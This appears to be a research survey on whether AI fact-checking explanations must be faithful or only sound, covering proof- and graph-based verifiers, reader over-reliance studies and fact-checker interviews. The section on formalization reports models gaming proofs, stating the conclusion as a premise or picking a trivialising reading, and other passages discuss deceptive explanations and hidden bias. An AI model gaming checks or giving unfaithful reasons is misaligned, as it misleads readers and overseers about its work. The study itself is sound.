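These can't all hold. The repair with the lowest penalty is to reverse the third, at 0.60, so the answer is that the rate didn't double. If the model's confidence in the third had been 0.95, the repair with the lowest penalty would have been to break the rule, at 0.80. The system discards broken rules, so the reader would get a graph in which the rate rose from 4.1% to 6.0% and also doubled, without the rule that connects the two. If the model favours a verdict strongly enough, the explanation can therefore lose the reasoning against it.

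On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the solver raised the share of rules that the beliefs satisfied from 86–88% to about 96%, while accuracy changed by at most one point. Kassner and colleagues claim that the graph is faithful to the overall system, but make no claim about how the language model reasons internally.

### A fixed procedure accepts whatever it receives

| Design | What a model decides | What is guaranteed |
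|---|---|---|
| Natural-logic proof | The pairs of phrases and their relations | The relations determine the verdict |
| Program | The steps and the answer to each | The answers determine the verdict, given the program |
| Argument graph | The arguments and their scores, and often the claim's starting score | The scores determine the verdict |
| Belief graph | The statements, the rules and the confidence in each | The answer comes from the cheapest repair |

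In a natural-logic proof about the unemployment claim, the model might pair "doubled" with "rose from 4.1% to 6.0%" and label the pair as alternation. The automaton would then return "refuted". The model may have chosen that label because it compared the figures, or because claims containing "doubled" are usually false. The proof would be the same either way, so it would faithfully show only how the label led to the verdict.

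ProoFVer's training makes this a realistic concern. Nobody had written natural-logic proofs for FEVER, so Krishna and colleagues generated them from dictionaries, databases and automatic word matching. Where these sources left a relation open, the researchers kept only the sequences of relations that led to the claim's known label. The model learned from proofs that the researchers had fitted to a verdict. For most claims, two sequences remained. When the researchers chose between them arbitrarily, the trained model's accuracy on FEVER's development set was only 58.3%, compared with 80.2% when they used the annotators' records to choose.

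In the symmetric version of FEVER, a claim's wording gives no clue to its verdict. Without extra training, ProoFVer judged 81.7% of these claims correctly, 7 points below its score on ordinary claims with the correct evidence supplied. CorefBERT fell by 20 points, to 68.5%. So ProoFVer seems to have relied much less on wording cues than CorefBERT did, though the automaton alone can't guarantee that.

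In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested more directly whether models adjust their proofs to reach a predetermined answer. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises it is given, but not that those premises match the original English.

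When told to prove a particular answer in a single pass, the models reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. They seldom forced a proof. On one dataset of 203 problems, after the researchers had removed faulty items, the models produced proofs of both the conclusion and its opposite for at most four problems in any set-up. On the other dataset, they did so for up to 11 of 100 problems, partly because of errors in the data.

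The results were worse when the models had to finalize the translation before writing the proof. GPT-5 added premises at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of these additions stated the conclusion as a premise. A program can catch such additions by comparing the two stages, but it can't catch DeepSeek-R1's errors this way because they were in the translation itself. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its chain of thought that one reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading. It had made a similar error in a single-pass run, where it turned a question about a design by Max into one about a design that Max adores.

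These logic exercises gave a model less reason to favour an answer in advance than a claim about a politician might. Even so, the model produced valid proofs from premises it had chosen because they made the proof work.

### Removing the stated reason

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) evaluates a comparable system from medicine, VERDICT, which decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Language models turn the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical constraints, and a solver determines whether the constraints can all hold at once. If they can't, the solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change.

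The researchers first tested ordinary language-model systems. When a system rejected a patient, another model edited the record to remove the stated reasons, a third model checked the edit, and the system judged the patient again. If the stated reasons had been the full explanation, the patient should now have been eligible. Five of the six set-ups changed their decision in 48.9% to 65.0% of cases, and the sixth in only 26.6%. Asking one system to list everything that would have to change raised its rate from 48.9% to 57.7%.

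An unchanged decision doesn't always mean the stated reason was false. A patient may fail two criteria when the explanation mentions only one. Some edits were also faulty, since a clinician who reviewed a sample judged only about 80% of them valid. The researchers tested only rejections, so the figures don't show whether the reasons for accepting a patient were any better.

For VERDICT, the corresponding rate is 100% by construction, because the solver derives both the decision and the facts that would reverse it from the same constraints. This result is proved for formalized inputs, whereas the other systems' rates are measured on edited text. When VERDICT judges an edited record, a language model has to read and formalize it again, and the paper acknowledges that this step can introduce errors.

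### What the formal step costs

Some claims don't fit the formal language. North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1976, which refutes the claim that it existed only from 1934 to 1940. ProoFVer compared the start and end years separately and labelled both pairs as alternation. The first label moved the automaton to "refuted", and the second moved it from there to "not enough info". Natural logic can't represent a range of years or calculate whether 6.0 is twice 4.1.

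A general solver can do that calculation. *VeriFin* (2026) uses one to check financial claims against company filings, but language models first have to propose the right figures, reporting periods and formula. A more expressive formal language can handle more claims, but it also creates more ways to mistranslate them.

Programs have a similar limit. Pan and colleagues examined 300 wrong verdicts on HoVer. For claims that need two facts, 71% of the errors came from a wrong answer within a correct program. For claims that need four facts, the program itself was wrong in 77% of cases. Their program writer also did poorly on claims whose steps aren't apparent from the wording, such as "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", which requires asking when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented. The system took four to five times as much computation as judging the claim directly.

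In VERDICT, translation errors affected only 10 of 363 decisions on one benchmark. However, the researchers had sampled 1,000 pairs of patients and trials and evaluated only the 363 for which a formal version of the trial was available. Missing information was a more common problem than translation, accounting for 31 of the 59 decisions that disagreed with the benchmark.

VERDICT's solver looks for any values of the unknown facts that would make the patient eligible. It accepted a 65-year-old man for a trial on blood clots in the lungs because he met the minimum age and nothing in his record ruled him out. It left 12 items for a doctor to confirm. This may be sensible for screening patients, but a fact-checker built the same way would accept every claim that the evidence didn't contradict. VeriFin instead abstains when it can't establish the necessary support.

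Formal explanations can also be hard to read. Kassner and colleagues' graphs contain over 350 statements per question on average. Krishna and colleagues replaced the logical symbols with English phrases before showing proofs to people. VERDICT has a language model turn the solver's output into prose, and one clinician preferred the result to two other systems' explanations in 24 of 32 comparisons. But the solver's guarantee doesn't cover that prose. The model could omit or misstate an assumption, so a careful reader would still need to see the constraints.

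### Contesting one step

A reader who disputes an ordinary justification can ask the model to reconsider, but the model may keep its verdict and write a new justification. With a fixed procedure, the reader can correct one step and recalculate the verdict.

ProoFVer wrongly supported the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh. Its proof paired "is mistakenly attributed" with "is a single by" and labelled the pair as forward entailment. A reader who changes that label to negation gets the correct verdict, "refuted". In a similar example from Freedman and colleagues, lowering the score of one fallacious argument from 0.9 to 0.5 changed their system's verdict on a true claim from "false" to "true".

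Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument in favour of a claim can never lower the claim's final score, but it may have no effect. For example, if one attacking argument already has a score of 1, the scores of other arguments attacking the same claim make no difference. The formula also works the same way whether or not a change is justified, so someone who wants the claim to be true can just as easily lower the score of a sound argument against it.

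Correcting the steps of a proof also doesn't help when the steps are right but the procedure that derives the verdict from them is wrong. ProoFVer gave the verdict "supported" to the claim that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, although the evidence describes it as a comedy drama. It labelled both "neither a drama" and "nor comedy" as negated by the evidence. Both labels are correct, but in the automaton, a second negation cancels the first. The proof faithfully explains how ProoFVer reached the wrong verdict, and a reader could get the right one only by entering a false label or changing the automaton.

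## How do unfaithful explanations affect the people who read them?

Most readers of a fact-check see a verdict and a paragraph of text, and can only decide whether to believe them. Readers over-rely on the system when they follow it even though it is wrong. To measure this, researchers have people judge claims with the system's help, then compare their accuracy on claims the system got right with their accuracy on claims it got wrong. A control group judges the same claims without help, because claims the system gets wrong also tend to be hard for people.

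Some studies ask people how much they trust the system instead of measuring what they do. This is a weaker measure because stated trust can differ from behavior, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) points out. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people's trust in answers based on retrieved documents didn't always match their quality.

### When ChatGPT's explanation is wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other people using facts from Wikipedia. Each worker got one of five kinds of help, with 16 workers per kind. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received ten Wikipedia passages before it gave a verdict and an explanation, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

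| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all the claims, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who had no help. Accuracy on those claims was 35% with the explanation alone and 43% with both the explanation and the passages, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each figure in the last column is based on only about 70 judgments.

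Whether explanations are better than passages therefore depends on how often the system is right. If the rates in the table held for other systems, readers would be more accurate overall with explanations than with passages once the system was right more than about 70% of the time, and more accurate than with two-sided arguments once it was right more than 60% of the time. If the system was right 95% of the time, readers would be right about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. Over-reliance would lower those readers' average accuracy only slightly, but they would miss most of the system's errors.

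People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then explained that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. If a verifier were trained to make its explanations always agree with its verdicts, readers would lose this warning.

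### How much does the explanation add to the verdict?

Si and colleagues never showed people ChatGPT's verdict alone, so the 35% could reflect trust in the verdict rather than the explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated these two effects. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

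| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both, but by only about five points for wrong answers, so most of the over-reliance was present without any explanation.

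Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a similar split with news headlines and trivia in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024). Their 1,192 participants rated how true each statement was from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's feedback, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label ("This is FALSE"), and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was wrong.

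Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected, and the explanation more easily persuaded those who rated themselves knowledgeable about a false headline.

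For false headlines, explanations that didn't logically support their label led to belief ratings 0.35 points lower than explanations that did, but the difference was not significant for true headlines.

The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be because someone who already doubts a false headline can change their rating only a little when an honest explanation confirms the doubt, but a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it. The paper also gets one of its trivia examples wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. This doesn't affect the results for headlines.

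### AI fact-checks of political headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group reported which headlines they believed, and another which they would share. Discernment is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones has a discernment of 20 points.

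ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change discernment (it fell by 4.5 points), while fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 points. The comparison is uneven because the human fact-checks were always right and also described the publisher's reputation, whereas ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. It identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but was unsure about 13 of the 20 true ones. The researchers also collected the data on human fact-checks about a year later.

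Some fact-checks did harm that the average doesn't show. When ChatGPT called true headlines false, belief in them fell by 13 points, and when it was unsure about false headlines, belief in them rose by 9 points. The first result comes from only four headlines and the second from only two, but they still suggest that an honest "not enough information" can mislead readers, who may take it to mean that a claim is plausible.

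### Different readers and different kinds of explanation

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), which reports interviews with fact-checkers about what they need, also reviews the few experiments on explainable fact-checking. In a 2024 experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, free-text explanations helped laypeople identify false information but didn't help journalists, who may already notice what such explanations point out. In another experiment, highlighted words and similar examples didn't change how true people thought a news story was, but made them more likely to follow the system's wrong predictions.

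An experiment by Liao, Sundar and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports that 291 participants saw six headlines in simulated social media posts, with fact-checks credited to either an AI system or humans. The fact-checks cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no reason. Participants trusted the two sources equally overall, but thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and humans were better at weighing evidence from several sources. They preferred some explanation to none.

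The explanation based on wording resembles a faithful explanation for a verifier that relied on the word "doubled". If readers expect AI systems to work that way, they might accept such an explanation more readily than its weak argument would suggest. But the researchers assigned the explanations to the posts, so the experiment can't show how readers respond to a true account of how a real verifier reached its verdict.

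### Did any of these experiments vary faithfulness?

The main experiments varied whether the verdict was right and what people saw beside it, but not whether the explanation correctly described how the system had reached its verdict. Danry and colleagues gave GPT-3 the label and had it complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because...", and Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct. So the honest explanations in both studies were post-hoc rationalizations, as were the deceptive or mistaken ones.

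To isolate the effect of faithfulness, an experiment would have to keep the claim and verdict the same, and show one group a faithful explanation and another an equally convincing unfaithful one. No fact-checking experiment seems to do this, at least among preprints. Studies of other tasks come closer, but most also change something besides faithfulness.

- **Random highlights.** Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had 327 people judge whether tweets were offensive. A classifier highlighted either the four words that most influenced it or four random words. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, random highlights lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale. But random words also look senseless, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test explanations that look sensible and are unfaithful.
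- **Deliberately false reasons.** In Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, language models suggested news headlines and explained their suggestions, sometimes under instructions to give a false explanation. The 99 participants trusted these responses as much as the others when they rated each one separately, but ranked them lower when they compared several. Nobody checked whether the supposedly honest explanations were faithful.
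- **Altered labels.** Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, showed people film reviews with a classification and highlighted words. In the deceptive version, they reversed the classification and highlighted words that supported the reversed one. Average agreement fell only from 3.74 to 3.58 out of 5. This tests whether people notice a wrong label, since the highlights did show what would have favoured it.

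Schneider and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that seems to come closest. A model based its decisions on prohibited features such as race and gender, and misleading explanations hid this. People could still come to trust these explanations when the predictions were correct. A fact-checking explanation might similarly hide that a verdict depended on the speaker's name.

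In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) provide some evidence that readers can't recognize an account of how an answer was reached. They gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Some people saw R1's own chain of thought, and others saw a defence of the answer that another model had written afterwards. People rated the defence helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the chain of thought. The chain of thought may not have been faithful either, but R1 wrote it before answering, whereas the model that wrote the defence had no part in producing the answer.

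### What could a reader find by checking the sources?

Suppose a reader opens the table of statistics behind the verdict that a city's unemployment did not double. Whether the reader can use the table to find a flaw in the justification depends on the kind of flaw.

| Problem | Can the reader find it? |
|---|---|
| The justification gives the 2021 rate as 5.0% instead of 6.0% | Yes, in the table |
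| It cites a page with no unemployment figures | Yes, by opening the page |
| It treats a rise from 4.1% to 6.0% as a doubling | Yes, with a calculator |
| It leaves out a survey that puts the 2021 rate at 8.2% | Only by searching further |
| The verifier reacted only to the word "doubled" | No |
| The verifier relied on an article from its training data | No |

In the last two cases, every figure in the justification matches the table. Rewording the claim and running the verifier again could reveal its reliance on the word "doubled", but readers of a published fact-check usually can't do that.

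This one fact-check leaves the reader with a true belief about unemployment, so any harm would probably come later. After reading several careful comparisons of figures, people may assume that the verifier always compares figures, and stop checking. The same verifier would also refute a true claim containing "doubled", and these readers would be less likely to notice the mistake. An experiment could test this by showing people a series of sound but unfaithful justifications, then measuring how often they accept the verifier's wrong verdicts on new claims.

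### Which remedies have researchers tested?

In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance, but it also lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% where ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim by inventing a fact. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The argument against it correctly ranked him fifth, while the argument for it repeated that he was third.

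Palod and colleagues report a better result for two-sided arguments. People who saw them accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answer and 58% for people who saw a one-sided defence. Those who saw two-sided arguments also accepted 68% of right answers, compared with 60% for those who saw only the answer. However, each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so the gap between 47% and 54% is about seven judgments. Palod and colleagues also conclude that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this, since people who saw the chain of thought accepted 54% of wrong answers, the same as those who saw only the answer.

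Sources were the most promising remedy in Kim and colleagues' study, where they lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. This probably depended on the sources being real and mostly accurate, so that they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. People clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, and some took links alone as a sign of credibility. Links to pages that don't support the answer, which are common in chatbots, could therefore make over-reliance worse.

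Kim and colleagues also found less over-reliance when an explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. Only three explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Highlighting contradictions for readers could still be an easy way to reduce over-reliance.

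People also have to use a checking tool for it to help. In an experiment with 477 people, described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a health chatbot gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. A warning icon alone did not reduce trust. A button for checking the answer did, but only among people who clicked it, and nearly half did so when they had the option. Those people may have been more sceptical to begin with. By contrast, DeVerna and colleagues found that when fact-checks were optional, people who chose to read them were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly called false, perhaps because they mostly checked headlines they already believed.

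These remedies help readers judge whether an answer is right, but they wouldn't show readers when a sound justification misdescribes how the verifier reached its verdict. A faithfulness score beside the explanation might. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested such a score in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants saw butterfly images or chest X-rays, with highlights that supposedly showed what a model had relied on. Each explanation had a very high or very low faithfulness score, and the highlights either matched expert knowledge or didn't. Participants then decided whether to recommend the model.

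People who didn't know the subject tended to go by the score, though not all of these results were statistically significant. People who knew it went by whether the highlights made sense to them. The students tended to go by the score for X-rays, but by their own knowledge for butterflies once the researchers had taught them how to tell the insects apart. A reader who can see that 6.0 is not twice 4.1 might likewise ignore a warning that the verifier never compared the two figures.

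## Must the explanation be faithful, or is a sound argument enough?

The main argument for requiring only a sound explanation is that readers can check the evidence without knowing how the verifier reached its verdict. A reader of the unemployment fact-check wants to know whether unemployment doubled. Anyone can check that in the official table, while hardly anyone can check what happened inside the model. The reader may therefore be right to ignore a low faithfulness score.

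In the 1930s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone discovers a conclusion from how they justify it. A chemist may get the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream, but other chemists will judge the idea by experiments. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter if a verifier first suspected the unemployment claim because of the word "doubled", as long as the figures refute it.

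The comparison holds only if a discovery can be rejected when its justification fails. A chemist has to give up a proposed structure if the experiments fail. In many fact-checking systems, the verifier decides the verdict first, and a text generator then has to justify it. A developer could instead withdraw any verdict that lacks a sound argument, but something other than the generator would have to judge the arguments.

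### Human reasoners

People also give reasons that didn't influence them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychology experiments that compared people's reports with their behaviour. In one, by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own views, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When the experimenters asked the participants what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions as their old ones. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

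Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own judgments are mostly working out what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than observing what did. Their reports are therefore accurate only when the real cause was noticeable and plausible. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued similarly in 2001 that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Ericsson and Simon opposed Nisbett and Wilson, and Hurlburt (1990), in *The debate over the validity of verbal reports*, treats the dispute as typical of how polarized opinion on introspection had become.

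Warren and colleagues interviewed professional fact-checkers, several of whom also struggled to describe how they decide on a verdict. Some mentioned instinct or a sense that comes with years of practice. Their published articles are tidier than the research behind them, which one fact-checker called chaotic.

Newsrooms deal with this by checking the argument. One Polish organisation publishes nothing until everyone on the team agrees, and an American journalist described redoing the fact-check of a single story about seven times. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) lists some of the principles PolitiFact's journalists follow, such as judging a claim by its exact wording, its context and what was known at the time. A colleague can check whether an article follows these principles without knowing what its author was thinking.

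Nisbett and Wilson's account is also a reason to worry about software, though it may seem unfair to ask more of software than of people. A verifier that explained its verdicts by naming plausible causes would give the same explanation whether it had used the figures or the word "doubled", so readers couldn't tell when the explanation was wrong. A single verifier that judges a million posts also applies the same prejudice to all of them, whereas newsrooms rely on colleagues with different views to catch one another's prejudices.

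### What a sound argument can hide

When the evidence settles a claim, hiding the shortcut that produced the verdict causes harm mostly in later cases, where the same shortcut may give the wrong verdict. A careful editor might notice that the evidence contradicts such a verdict, but a faithful explanation of the earlier one would have revealed the shortcut in advance. The developer would also have known to look for the fault in the verifier's training rather than, for example, its search engine.

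A bigger problem arises when the evidence is mixed. Suppose two politicians from different parties each claim that a tax cut created jobs, and one good study supports them while another doesn't. The verifier has a learned bias toward one party. It rates that party's claim "mostly true", citing the favourable study, and the other "misleading", citing the unfavourable one. Each justification reports its study accurately and gives a fair reason for its verdict, so someone who read only one would probably find nothing wrong. They could detect the bias only by comparing the two justifications, or by swapping the politicians' names and running the verifier again.

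A sound argument is a much better safeguard for claims about simple facts than for claims that call for judgment. Requiring the argument to address contrary evidence helps, but two careful fact-checkers could still weigh the same studies differently.

Faithfulness can't replace soundness either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses scientists who train a model to predict a phenomenon and then explain the model to learn about the phenomenon. The model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and the explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness wouldn't show that the phenomenon works the way the model does, and that showing this takes outside evidence, such as an experiment. But they accept that someone can be justified in believing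 a reliable model's prediction without knowing why it is right.

Their argument is about science, but it also applies to fact-checking. Even if a verifier that relies on the word "doubled" is usually right, a faithful explanation of its verdict gives readers only a reason to doubt the unemployment claim. They still need the table to see why the claim is wrong.

### Do fact-checkers ask for faithfulness?

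Warren and colleagues spoke to ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. Most of what the fact-checkers described is closer to replicability, meaning that readers can repeat the steps and reach the same verdict, than to faithfulness. Nine raised replicability and three raised faithfulness. Warren and colleagues still conclude that explanations should "trace the model's reasoning path", which sounds like a demand for faithfulness.

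One Polish fact-checker described telling readers which website to open, which page of a database to find and what to compare it with. Readers who follow such instructions test the claim themselves, and the test works just as well if the tool that wrote the instructions reached its own verdict another way.

Opinions on faithfulness were divided. Three fact-checkers wanted explanations that they could easily understand and pass on to readers, even if these didn't show how the tool worked. One of them was talking about a detector of manipulated video, which could point out suspicious moments for readers to look at themselves. She accepted that "maybe it's not working like that, inside this black box". But an American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

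The same journalist said it would be useful, for example, for the tool to report that it had searched all of someone's tweets from the past 12 months and then narrowed them down with certain keywords. Such a report is useful only if it is true. If the tool reports that it found nothing, a reader can't tell from the empty result whether it searched thoroughly, badly or not at all. For a verdict of "not enough information", the description of the search is one of the premises of the argument, so an invented search makes the argument unsound.

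In these cases, a sound argument requires some faithfulness. This kind is easy to provide, because ordinary software can record its searches and the pages it opened. So the fact-checkers are mainly asking for an accurate log and an argument that others can repeat. Neither would show why the model produced one verdict rather than another.

They did want help deciding when to rely on a tool, though. Seven wanted to know about its origins, especially its training data. One complained that an opaque tool may offer a justification but no "warrant", meaning a reason to trust what it produces. A log of searches wouldn't provide that, but a faithful explanation or a good record on similar claims might. Because the interviews covered only ten people and many different tools, they are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion is.

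### Can soundness be made precise?

Kotonya and Toni (2024) define properties for explanations made of arguments that support or attack one another. Some verifiers compute their verdicts from graphs of such arguments, but the definitions apply to any explanation in this form. Each argument has a strength, and an explanation is "dialectically faithful" if these strengths fit the model's confidence in the verdict.

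| Model's confidence | What the explanation must look like |
|---|---|
| Top | No argument reaches a conclusion that contradicts the verdict |
| High | The arguments for the verdict are stronger than those attacking them |
| Low | The arguments for the verdict are weak, or a stronger argument contradicts it |

"Acceptability" is a simpler version in which every argument either wins or loses. If the model is confident, the arguments for its verdict must belong to a group that answers every attack on them. If the model isn't confident, at least one attack must go unanswered. (The formal definition for confident verdicts seems to require the opposite, but the plain-language summary and the examples fit this reading.)

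Suppose an explanation refutes the unemployment claim on the grounds that the rate rose only from 4.1% to 6.0%. An attacking argument is that a survey puts the 2021 rate at 8.2%, and a reply is that the survey covered only people under 25. The explanation is acceptable for a confident verdict if it includes this reply, but otherwise only for a low-confidence one.

This captures part of what makes an argument good, since a confident verdict shouldn't leave a serious objection unanswered. Kotonya and Toni also define circularity, which rules out arguments that support one another in a loop. But none of these properties requires the premises to be true. If the survey had covered all adults, the reply would be false but would defend the verdict equally well. An explanation that left out the survey would also pass, because it would contain no attacks to answer. A test of soundness would therefore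 have to check the premises and have someone else look for objections.

Despite its name, dialectical faithfulness also doesn't measure whether an explanation reflects the process that produced the verdict. The only fact it uses about the verifier is the verifier's confidence. It could therefore expose a one-sided argument for a verdict the verifier was unsure about, but it couldn't show that a verifier was 95% confident because of the word "doubled".

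### Sound routes that experts didn't take

Another approach is to compare a model's argument with an expert's. *Beyond Verdicts*, from August 2026, uses 84 false health claims that each misrepresent a real scientific study, and reviews in which experts explain the error. Three models judged each claim with access to the full study.

When a model correctly answered "incorrect", the researchers broke its explanation into lines of reasoning, each leading from the study's findings to one fallacy, such as hasty generalization. A line matched the experts' reasoning if it identified the same fallacy on similar grounds. If it didn't, the researchers checked whether it was supported by the study, relevant to the claim and enough to justify the verdict.

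| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that match the experts' | 19% | 10% | 12% |
| Lines that match or are otherwise valid | 82% | 80% | 87% |
| Claims called "incorrect", with the study | 75% | 73% | 45% |
| Claims called "incorrect", without the study | 85% | 82% | 77% |

Most of the models' reasoning differed from the experts' but was still valid by these checks. This is a good reason not to judge an argument's soundness by how closely it resembles an expert's. It is also a reason not to treat a sound argument as evidence of how the model decided, because when several good arguments lead to the same verdict, a model can easily write one that it didn't use.

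The last two rows add to that doubt. All three models rejected more claims when they hadn't seen the study, although the instructions also differed. Every claim was false, so a model could have reached the right verdict by being suspicious of health claims in general or by remembering the published reviews. The researchers didn't test what caused the verdicts, so they can't tell whether a model that argued well from the study needed it to reach its verdict.

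The checks behind the validity figures were also a little lenient. The three models being tested also judged relevance and sufficiency. One of the researchers rechecked the lines that had failed the grounding test, knowing which model had written each one. After this recheck, Qwen's share of lines that differed from the experts' but had support in the study rose from 50% to 81%.

### Does the answer depend on the use?

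Some uses of explanations might require faithfulness and others only soundness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) partly support this compromise in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They think most uses require faithfulness, and that the use determines which test of faithfulness is appropriate. They show that two of these tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A developer therefore has to decide whether highlighting a sentence means that the verdict needed it or that the sentence was enough on its own.

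Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a plausible reason that played no part in the decision isn't enough. The notices are partly meant to discourage discrimination, and a lender who could give any plausible reason could hide a refusal that depended on a protected characteristic. The duty dates from 1976, when many lenders used simple scorecards or their own judgment. People's ability to give false reasons was therefore an argument for requiring true ones, which weakens the case for excusing software because people give false reasons too.

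The notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances, and this affects which reasons they should list. In one of the paper's examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason would. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

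The analysis covers highlighted features and passages, not written justifications, but the same question applies to verifiers. A reader may want to know whether the cited evidence was enough for the verdict, while someone disputing the verdict needs to know what would have changed it.

### A reader, a fact-checker and a platform

A reader with a question about a simple fact needs only a sound argument with real sources, provided that somebody checks it. Few readers open the sources, so most are trusting the publisher. The publisher therefore needs to know how often the verifier is wrong and on which kinds of claim, and faithful explanations could help it find out.

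A professional fact-checker will check the argument before publishing it, and needs an accurate log of the searches to do so. Faithfulness matters more for the claims that nobody checks. If a fact-checker has a verifier sort 1,000 claims and reviews only the 100 that it refutes, nobody reads the justifications for the other 900. A fact-checker who knew that the verifier relied on certain words would know which of the 900 to review.

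A platform that removes posts also owes reasons to the people who wrote them. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services in the EU to give affected users "a clear and specific statement of reasons". This applies when a service removes, blocks or demotes a post as illegal or contrary to its terms, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A false claim about unemployment usually isn't illegal, so a platform that removes one would normally do so under its own rules.

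The Act also requires the statement to include the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, and any use of automated means in the decision. This seems to require faithfulness, but the duty falls on the platform, not on its model. If a system removed the post because of its author's name, a statement that mentions only the unemployment figures would list facts the system didn't rely on. But if a moderator had reviewed the figures and confirmed the removal, the platform could reasonably answer that it had relied on them.

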